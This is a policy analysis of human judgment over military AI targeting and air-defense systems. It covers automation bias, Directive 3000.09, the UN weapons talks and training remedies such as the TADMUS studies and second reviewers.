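Operators may feel less responsible than the rules assume. The Belgian participants rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 when they decided alone and 69 with AI advice, and it was slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15. Salatino and colleagues see this as an ethical concern. But the drop is small, and the participants may be perceiving their responsibility accurately, since someone who takes advice has shared the decision.

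Elish's idea doesn't excuse an operator when a competent person in the same seat, with the same information, could have told that the machine was wrong. Investigators thought the captain of the Gettysburg could have, but the sailors who hadn't heard about the IFF faults probably could not.

Commanders could reply that blame keeps people careful. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* provides some support for this. In its experiment, participants rejected wrong advice more often when more money was at stake, and were more likely to check the advice even though checking cost them money. But they had a calculator that could show them whether the advice was right. If people have no such check, threatening them can change how often they refuse recommendations, but it can't help them identify which ones to refuse.

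### When there is no time to review anything

Some defensive decisions must be made too quickly for careful human review. If a missile is 15 seconds from a ship, it will hit before the review is finished. Defenders of automatic fire argue that people should exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing when to switch the system on, which area it may fire into and what a tracked object must do to count as a threat.

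Deciding when to allow automatic fire can be real judgment, and J can measure it. Suppose that over a deployment a ship's software would wrongly label 100 friendly aircraft as missiles, and 80 of those mistakes would happen while the carrier's jets are landing, which takes up 10 percent of the time. Real missiles are equally likely at any hour. A captain who switches automatic fire off during landings, without examining any individual track, prevents 80 percent of the wrong automatic shots and 10 percent of the right ones. J is the difference between those two rates, 0.70.

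Unlike the 20-second reviewer, the captain had hours to think and a flight schedule that was independent of the radar. But the rule depends on its assumptions. If the enemy learned the schedule and launched half of its missiles during landings, J would drop to 0.30, and someone would have to notice and change the rule. Dekker and Woods found a related weakness in software that alerts a controller when a limit is crossed, because designers typically set the limit so that the alert comes too early or too late.

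Bode and Watts accept that control exercised before a system is used matters, but they object to relying on it. They think the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use is decisive, and they warn that militaries have come to treat a minimal human role as normal. Their objection is strongest when a rule written months earlier is applied to a situation its drafters did not foresee, such as a crowded civilian air corridor beside a gunfight. It is weaker for the last seconds of a missile's flight, when a person at the console could only add delay.

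The argument from speed also applies to fewer cases than its defenders sometimes imply, namely those in which a weapon is about to hit something. A building that has been on a target list for years will usually still be there after a 30-minute review. If its reviewer gets only 20 seconds, that is because someone decided how many targets to strike that day and how many people would check them.

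## What do military rules and treaty talks require of the human?

The main military rules and treaty texts on human control mostly require that a trained person stay responsible for the use of force and that there be some way to stop a weapon. None of them sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, and several don't apply to software that only recommends targets and leaves the strike to a person.

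### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require such control over every individual attack. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The group was therefore worried about nominal human control as well as weapons with no human involved.

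*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control. Suppose a commander launches ten drones with orders to destroy any radar they find in a valley over the next six hours. The commander controls the weapons, since nobody else can launch them, but the drones choose the radars. Whether the commander controls each attack depends on whether "attack" means the whole mission or each dive on a radar.

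The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognizes their moral responsibility for it.

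Neither condition requires anyone to approve each shot. A captain who switches off automatic fire whenever friendly jets are landing could satisfy both. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition even though its crew approved the launch. The coalition had an overriding reason not to shoot its own aircraft, but the computer's classification criteria were too broad and the battery lacked the IFF codes that might have revealed the mistake. It is doubtful that the battery met the tracing condition either, because the crew didn't know how often the computer misclassified aircraft, and the people who knew were not running the battery.

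This account is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for preventing one. An inspector could not easily measure whether a system responds to the relevant reasons, and people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. If only the commanders' reasons count, software that faithfully carried out a policy of accepting many civilian deaths would meet the standard.

The group Article 36 no longer treats the phrase as sufficient by itself. It told diplomats that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" and need specific obligations to give them substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

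### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Its main policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), updates a 2012 version and calls for designs that let commanders and operators apply that judgment when they use force. The directive also requires training and displays that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require anyone to approve every engagement or to control the weapon constantly. "Appropriate" has no formal definition, and Just Security reports that American diplomats described the vagueness in 2016 as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

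The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the American reasoning. A system defending against drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city, so no single threshold would suit both. American diplomats also argue that the law of war already requires human judgment for the most important tasks, which are telling fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They think a fixed standard would handicap the United States against enemies who ignore it. They also think commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

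The Tornado case is another argument for the word "judgment". The Patriot crew controlled the launch but had little basis for judging what they were shooting at. A military could satisfy a demand for control by adding a button, without helping the operator judge the target.

But the directive's wording removes much of this advantage. It requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, which is weaker than requiring that they have the conditions to do so. A console that displays all the evidence could formally comply even if its operator has ten seconds to read it. The Pentagon also decides what level of judgment is appropriate for its own weapons, and outsiders rarely learn what it chose.

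Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute article is more sympathetic to a flexible standard, but warns that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. It cites the disputed reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza. The criticism is fair even if those reports are wrong, because a commander could not tell from the phrase "appropriate levels" whether 20 seconds is too short.

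### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, including Aegis and Patriot. It classifies finding and ranking targets for an operator as a semi-autonomous function when software inside the weapon system does it. A separate program that compiles a target list for a headquarters largely falls outside the directive, even if that list determines what the weapons hit.

The error that led to the strike on the school in Minab was in the intelligence records, so better testing of the missile would not have found it.

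The law of war applies to such a strike whatever software the staff used. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These duties are the best support for the American view that existing law is enough. The weak point is the word "feasible", because what a staff can feasibly check depends on how many targets its commanders give it each day.

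On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to have come out by early December.

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to treat software that selects targets and directs drones as a weapon in its own right, which would close part of the gap. But CSIS's proposed definition of an autonomous weapon covers software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A targeting program could fall outside that definition because an officer has to click "approve", even if the officer approves everything. The directive's semi-autonomous category might still cover the program if the Pentagon extended that category to software. Just Security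 notes a similar uncertainty about AI agents that draft courses of action for commanders.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets a standard for reviewing a target. The House proposal of 2026 comes closest to setting one, because it focuses on the software's effect on the decision rather than on the weapon.

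### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. The expert group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. They should also train operators, provide understandable interfaces, and prevent or reduce automation bias as much as possible.

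Some of these measures could save lives even when the operator fails to notice an error. For example, a weapon limited to three engagements can carry out at most three mistaken attacks before someone has to reconsider its use.

However, the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Its measure on automation bias wouldn't apply to the software used by an officer who approves names from a list, even though that officer is highly exposed to the bias. The measure would help someone who is deciding whether to switch on an autonomous weapon or supervising one in veto mode, but even for them the draft sets no minimum time and requires no separate evidence. A state could also satisfy the measure on deactivation without giving anyone the power to stop the weapon, because the wording accepts a self-destruct mechanism instead.

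On the last day of the talks in September 2026, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the scope depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a program that gave officers 37,000 names to approve probably would not count as an autonomous weapon, but a Patriot battery could, even while its crew approves every launch, because it has an automatic mode.

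The experts reached consensus on 4 September after a week of argument over the human role, including the order of the words used to describe it. "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that week, Israel's delegate explained that the old phrase suggested ongoing human control of the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted people to be able to exercise their judgment earlier, in design, mission planning and activation.

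A more important dispute was whether the listed measures were optional. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon, only control of its effects, but it insisted that every measure was part of a minimum. It also asked for the limit on the number of engagements to be restored after a later draft dropped it. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, a state could train its operators, skip the limits on targets and area, and still claim to have followed the text.

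The final report was weaker than many states wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had argued in a paper for the talks that those requirements helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

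They were also the closest the draft came to specifying what information a person needs. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, quotes the chair as saying that the final report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That understanding would help a commander decide whether to launch the weapon, but someone who knows how a weapon usually behaves may still not know why it has just labeled a particular truck a rocket launcher.

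On 21 November the convention's members agreed to hold further talks on developing new rules within two years, but left open whether any rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, whose count Human Rights Watch cites, had found 70 of the convention's parties in favor of negotiating a treaty. That is a majority, but decisions need consensus, so a single objector can block them. Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

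Even a binding text might change little for the human operator. Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself the forms and methods of control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard.

### Has air defense lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that these requirements are weak because decades of practice with systems like Aegis and Patriot have made a minimal human role seem acceptable. Militaries automated one task after another, the crews' part shrank, and what was left came to look like adequate human control, though no government had negotiated that standard. If they are right, diplomats risk making this minimal role the legal standard.

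The Geneva transcripts offer some support. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defense, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully. Air defense is a good example, but the proposal also applied to weapons that circle for hours. Diplomats could have written an exception for air defense and kept the stricter rule for other weapons. Even the ICRC defended its list of measures partly by saying that they reflect what militaries already do with existing autonomous weapons.

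Other evidence counts against the argument. Air defense practice has not always moved toward less human involvement. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army gave Patriot its Weapon Safe feature, which requires explicit consent, and the Navy still favors its sailors' own identifications over automatic ones. American diplomats also treat air defense as a special case that needs less human input than other weapons, which suggests that its habits have not become the standard for all weapons. Finally, a country buying its first missile defense would have the same few seconds to decide, so the speed of missiles alone may explain why automatic fire is accepted.

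Bode and Watts's explanation is weakest for target lists. The number of targets and the thresholds commanders accepted would explain the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, and there is no sign that anyone took the idea from air defense. The 28 systems in their catalog are all air defenses, so they can't show whether the practice spread to target lists. A better test would be whether militaries with long experience of automated air defense demand less review of non-urgent targets than militaries without it.

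### Two declarations on advice and nuclear weapons

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closer to the problem because it covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Governments that endorse it accept that people who use such systems, or approve their use, need enough training to understand the systems' limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also calls for methods and documentation that the military's own personnel can audit, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

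The declaration is not legally binding, and it treats automation bias as a training problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked IFF codes, and training its crew could not have fixed that.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement mattered politically because China had not endorsed the declaration. On paper, the statement rules out handing the launch decision to a computer, but it does not define human control or provide a way to verify compliance.

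A requirement that humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons does not address the advice they receive. In the simulated North Korean crisis described earlier, 31 percent of the people with a reliable AI adviser launched a nuclear strike, and in every case a human made the decision. An early version of the Political Declaration called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would have covered the assessment behind a launch as well as the launch itself. The revised version left that passage out.

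### Time, information, skill and refusal

| Rule | Time to review | Information | Skill | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | As much checking as is feasible | Verify that the target is military | Not specified | Duty to cancel if the target proves not to be military |
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum | Understandable displays | Training | Operators can deactivate functions; nothing on penalties for refusing |
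| Political Declaration | No minimum | Documentation that personnel can audit | Training, including on automation bias | Ability to switch systems off |
| UN expert draft, December 2025 | No minimum | Understandable interfaces | Training | Deactivation or self-destruction |
| Biden–Xi statement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A human decides |

Governments accept requirements for skill most easily, perhaps because training barely limits their freedom of action. A minimum review time would be much harder to negotiate because it would limit how many targets a given staff could approve in a day. A workable rule would have to exempt defense against attacks already in progress, but it could still cover planned strikes.

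None of these rules protects a person who refuses a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Soldiers have a general duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, but that is little help to someone with a vague doubt about a score of 92 percent, because approving the strike might be legal.

### A supplier's limits

The AI company Anthropic has also tried to set limits by contract. In February 2026, it fell out with the Pentagon over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. The Lieber Institute article reports that the Pentagon resisted additional restrictions on such weapons and on mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

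A supplier could in principle set more precise terms than diplomats have. It could, for example, refuse to let its model rank people as targets unless the reviewer can also see the underlying intelligence. But it would struggle to check what happens on a classified network, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy from a competitor. An agreement that relies on existing policy is also as vague as that policy's phrase "appropriate levels". Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that act without a person, so it would not have restricted Claude's supporting role in Maven, where officers approved the strikes.

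## What helps commanders keep independent judgment when time is short?

Most of these rules rely on training to keep people from deferring to machines. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy funded Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that tested training and better displays for about nine years. It studied how officers judge ambiguous aircraft under pressure but not how they respond to wrong advice from software, so its lessons for decision support are partly indirect.

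### Showing the evidence against

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report tests in which experienced officers struggled with the Navy's existing consoles. The officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first view of a threat regardless of what happened later. Investigators had suspected the Vincennes's crew of similar mistakes.

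The researchers designed a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting from the command center. It plotted a selected aircraft's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. A later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested in 1988. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the software's assessment of a track, what was still unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept the assessment. For example, calling an aircraft a threat may require assuming that it carries a weapon, and a captain who notices the assumption can send a friendly jet to check.

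Eight expert teams each played two scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not at the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

These gains are useful, but Morrison and colleagues give no figures for mistaken shots at friendly or neutral aircraft, the kind of error that led to the program. Officers liked the panel of evidence and thought it would help prevent such shots. However, they mostly looked at other parts of the display, and the researchers could not measure what each part contributed. The panel is promising, but the experiment doesn't show that it would prevent a crew from shooting down an airliner.

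### Training officers to doubt their own story

TADMUS researchers also taught officers to question their conclusions. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (1998) describes a method in which an officer builds a story that explains everything a contact has done, tests it against the evidence, and asks how many strained assumptions it needs. The officer then prepares in case the story is wrong.

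One training example is a real incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared close to an American ship, flew toward it at the speed of a military aircraft, ignored radio warnings and then began to circle. The tactical action officer thought it might be an attacker whose radar had failed. The captain thought it was more likely an American pilot with a broken radio, flying a poor version of the triangular pattern that identifies a returning aircraft. He kept the ship's weapons ready anyway, but his explanation turned out to be correct.

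To practice this kind of thinking, trainees imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong. They must explain how it could be wrong given the same evidence. The crystal ball then rules out that explanation, and they have to find another.

In one study, 40 officers took 90 minutes of this training, while 20 others heard an unrelated lecture and discussed problems in their jobs. In one of the two test scenarios, 77 percent of the trained officers agreed with the expert who designed the scenario about the contact's intent, compared with 43 percent of the others. Training made no difference in the other scenario. A second study, with 35 officers, also found a gain in only one scenario, from 60 to 81 percent. It had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. *Evaluation Of The Critical Thinking Course Of The NATO Innovation Hub* found in a pilot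 of the course that taking the tests was enough to raise people's scores.

The trained officers did better in the first study, where they were somewhat less inclined to treat an approaching aircraft as hostile. The aircraft could have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. The officers may have reasoned better, or they may just have become slower to suspect an attack. A scenario in which the apparent rescuer did attack would help show which. The researchers also paused the simulation while officers wrote their answers, so the studies don't show how officers reason while events continue.

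The training did not lower officers' confidence in either study, and Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report the same for Army officers in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*. This is some evidence against the fear that teaching commanders to doubt will leave them unable to act.

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports the last TADMUS experiment, which compared eight six-person teams of Navy officers who had both the displays and training with eight teams who had neither. After each practice scenario, the trained teams replayed events and identified where they had failed to pass on information. They later communicated better than the other teams, which might have helped on the Vincennes.

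Johnston and colleagues combined each team's performance with its members' workload into an efficiency score:

*E* = (*z*(performance) − *z*(workload)) / √2

Each *z* is the distance above or below the average, in standard deviations, so a positive *E* means good performance for the effort. The trained teams and the others barely differed on actions taken on time, averaging 0.01 and −0.05. For correct but late actions, the averages were 0.14 and −0.18. The researchers conclude that the trained teams worked more deliberately. Deliberation helps if the contact is a lost airliner, but a correct response to a missile is useless if it comes too late. The result is also tentative, because the researchers could not assign teams at random.

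Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the full TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours. They cut it to about five and a half for their experiment by concentrating on decisions and teamwork. Stress management was not a priority, so the final test of this program about stress provides little evidence of whether training can help people withstand it.

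### What the Army changed after 2003

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) argues that Patriot crews needed years of preparation. It cites an estimate that reaching even the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. An American officer could qualify to run a Patriot engagement after about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. These comparisons show that other organizations require longer preparation, but not that their people make fewer mistakes.

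Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to find out where Patriot was unreliable and to tell the crews, so that operators could trust it in some situations and check it in others. Adding a few surprises to the exercises would not be enough, because a surprise that appears in every course becomes routine.

The Army adopted part of this. Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees also learned to query the system about how it had classified a track, though this is a limited check because the answer comes from the same radar and software as the original classification. But courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one.

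In 2007, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that some operations of an upgraded Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2014, it called the training inadequate for complex engagements and noted that there was no money to fix it. It reached the same conclusion about the training in 2017.

The Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past fratricides, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), although the system still has one. That change would probably have saved the F/A-18C but not the Tornado, because a Patriot crew approved the launch that hit the Tornado.

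### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for relying too much on AI into two main groups. One group makes people consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is.

Hiding the software's answer until an analyst has recorded their own is a simple way to make the analyst consider the evidence. The analyst might look at a satellite image, write "possibly a school", and only then see the label "military, 94 percent", which would make the disagreement hard to overlook.

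Most of the evidence on what helps comes from outside the military. In luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey, people coped better with time pressure if they looked at the X-ray before getting advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

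Committing to an answer doesn't guarantee that people will defend it, though. Holbrook's participants also answered first and still mostly deferred to the robot. An analyst who can still see the image would have a better reason to stick with their answer.

A recorded first answer is also useful afterward. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, acceptance alone doesn't distinguish people who already agreed with the AI from people who deferred to it. With first answers on file, a military could count how often each analyst gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one, at least for targets whose true nature later became known. But recording a first answer takes time, and if the daily quota leaves only 20 seconds per target, analysts will probably type a guess to get to the next screen.

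### When explanations increase trust in wrong advice

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online recruits 76 percent. People without the AI did significantly better on the same questions. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect.

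A likely reason is that people can judge whether an argument sounds sensible much faster than they can check whether it is true. For the school in Minab, "this building is inside a Revolutionary Guard base" would have sounded like a good explanation. A TADMUS-style line stating that the label assumed nothing had changed since the last update would have given a reviewer something to check. But it would have helped only if people read it, and the military reportedly ignored the software's warnings about old intelligence.

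### Practicing with a system that fails

People learn more directly that a system can fail when they see it fail. In the simulated North Korean crisis, people who had seen the AI fail once launched about as rarely as people without AI. But many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting their software after its first mistake, and a crew that dismisses every alert is no more useful than one that believes every alert. Instructors would need to mix false alarms with surprising alerts that turn out to be real, and to score crews on how they respond to both.

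Instructors could adapt training to how much each crew trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out to test whether people who report high trust in an AI are more likely to accept its next wrong answer, and people who report low trust are more likely to reject its next right one. If so, an instructor could present an AI failure to a crew that has grown too trusting, and a correct but unlikely warning to a crew that has grown dismissive.

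Such lessons probably don't last. The TADMUS studies tested officers on the same day or within about two weeks, so they didn't measure what remains after months of correct advice. If a system makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and a crew handles 20 a day, the crew will see an error about every 50 days and may never learn that it was an error. If supervisors secretly planted an error in every 100 recommendations, the crew would see one every five days and could learn immediately whether they had caught it. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A fake target in a real strike system would be much more dangerous because everyone might approve it, so the software would have to keep it from reaching any weapon.

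### A second reviewer who knows something different

The 30-minute reviewer in the earlier example let 20 of 100 wrong strikes through and stopped 45 of 900 right ones. A second reviewer of equal skill could check the 875 approved strikes against separate intelligence. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, this would cut the wrong strikes from 20 to about 4, but it would take about 440 more hours and stop another 43 right strikes. If the second reviewer has the same evidence and makes the same mistakes, as the two Patriot batteries probably did, both reviewers will approve all 20 wrong strikes.

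The second person must also be able to affect the decision, unlike the officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the track might be an airliner. TADMUS researchers proposed training leaders to mention missing or conflicting evidence in their regular updates, so that others would volunteer what they knew. They also wanted team members to argue against one another's conclusions. Hawley and colleagues recommended a similar practice from aviation, crew resource management, which trains pilots to use everyone's information. These habits take little time once a crew has learned them, but they depend on a captain who wants to hear objections.

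### How long can a commander afford to wait?

A slow decision can lose a ship or a city, so a delay has to be worth its risk. As before, let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *F* the cost of a false shot and *M* the cost of a miss. Let *q* be the chance that waiting reveals a mistake if the contact is harmless, and *d* the added chance that a real attack succeeds because of the wait. If waiting never makes anyone call off a correct shot, it is worthwhile when:

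(1 − *p*) × *q* × *F* > *p* × *d* × *M*

If a contact is 90 percent likely to be hostile, both errors are equally bad, and waiting has a 30 percent chance of exposing a mistake, a commander should accept up to about 3 percentage points of added risk from waiting. If the contact may be a missile heading for a city, and a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false shot, the limit falls to about 0.03 points. Waiting to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow adds almost no risk, so even a small chance of finding a mistake justifies it. But a delay is usually useless if nobody looks for new evidence, because the chance of exposing a mistake is then close to zero.

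TADMUS training taught officers a rougher version of this test, in which they were to act at once unless the risk of delay was acceptable, a mistake would be costly and the situation was unusual. Experienced officers were better at finding time to think. Junior officers stopped thinking once the ship was within the manual's range for the enemy's weapon, while senior officers asked at what range this enemy had actually fired before, and prepared a quick response in case they were wrong.

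| Remedy | Time available | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes and limits set in advance | Seconds | Army practice, not an experiment | Can block a necessary shot |
| Displays of evidence for and against | Minutes | Navy officers, as part of a larger display | More to read in a crisis |
| Critical-thinking and team training | Minutes | Navy and Army officers | Hours of instruction, and probably refreshers |
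| Judging before seeing the advice | Minutes to hours | Luggage screening and medicine | Analysts' time |
| Explanations | Minutes to hours | Mostly civilians | Can increase trust in wrong advice |
| Practice with failures | Any, once learned | A mostly inexpert group in a simulated crisis | Can lead to general distrust |
| Second reviewer with separate data | Minutes to hours | Case evidence from shootdowns | Staff time, and some right strikes stopped |
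| Planned delay | Minutes to hours | Mostly civilians, in experiments on time pressure | Some targets escape |

With only seconds left, commanders depend on choices they made earlier, such as requiring human approval before the system fires on aircraft, banning automatic fire inside civilian air corridors, or capping the number of shots. But these limits restrain only the machine. A ban on automatic fire would not have saved Flight 655, because Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself.

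For planned strikes, the main drawback of waiting for a second reviewer or a new satellite image is that the same staff approve fewer targets a day. Commanders who want 1,000 decisions an hour will find that hard to accept.
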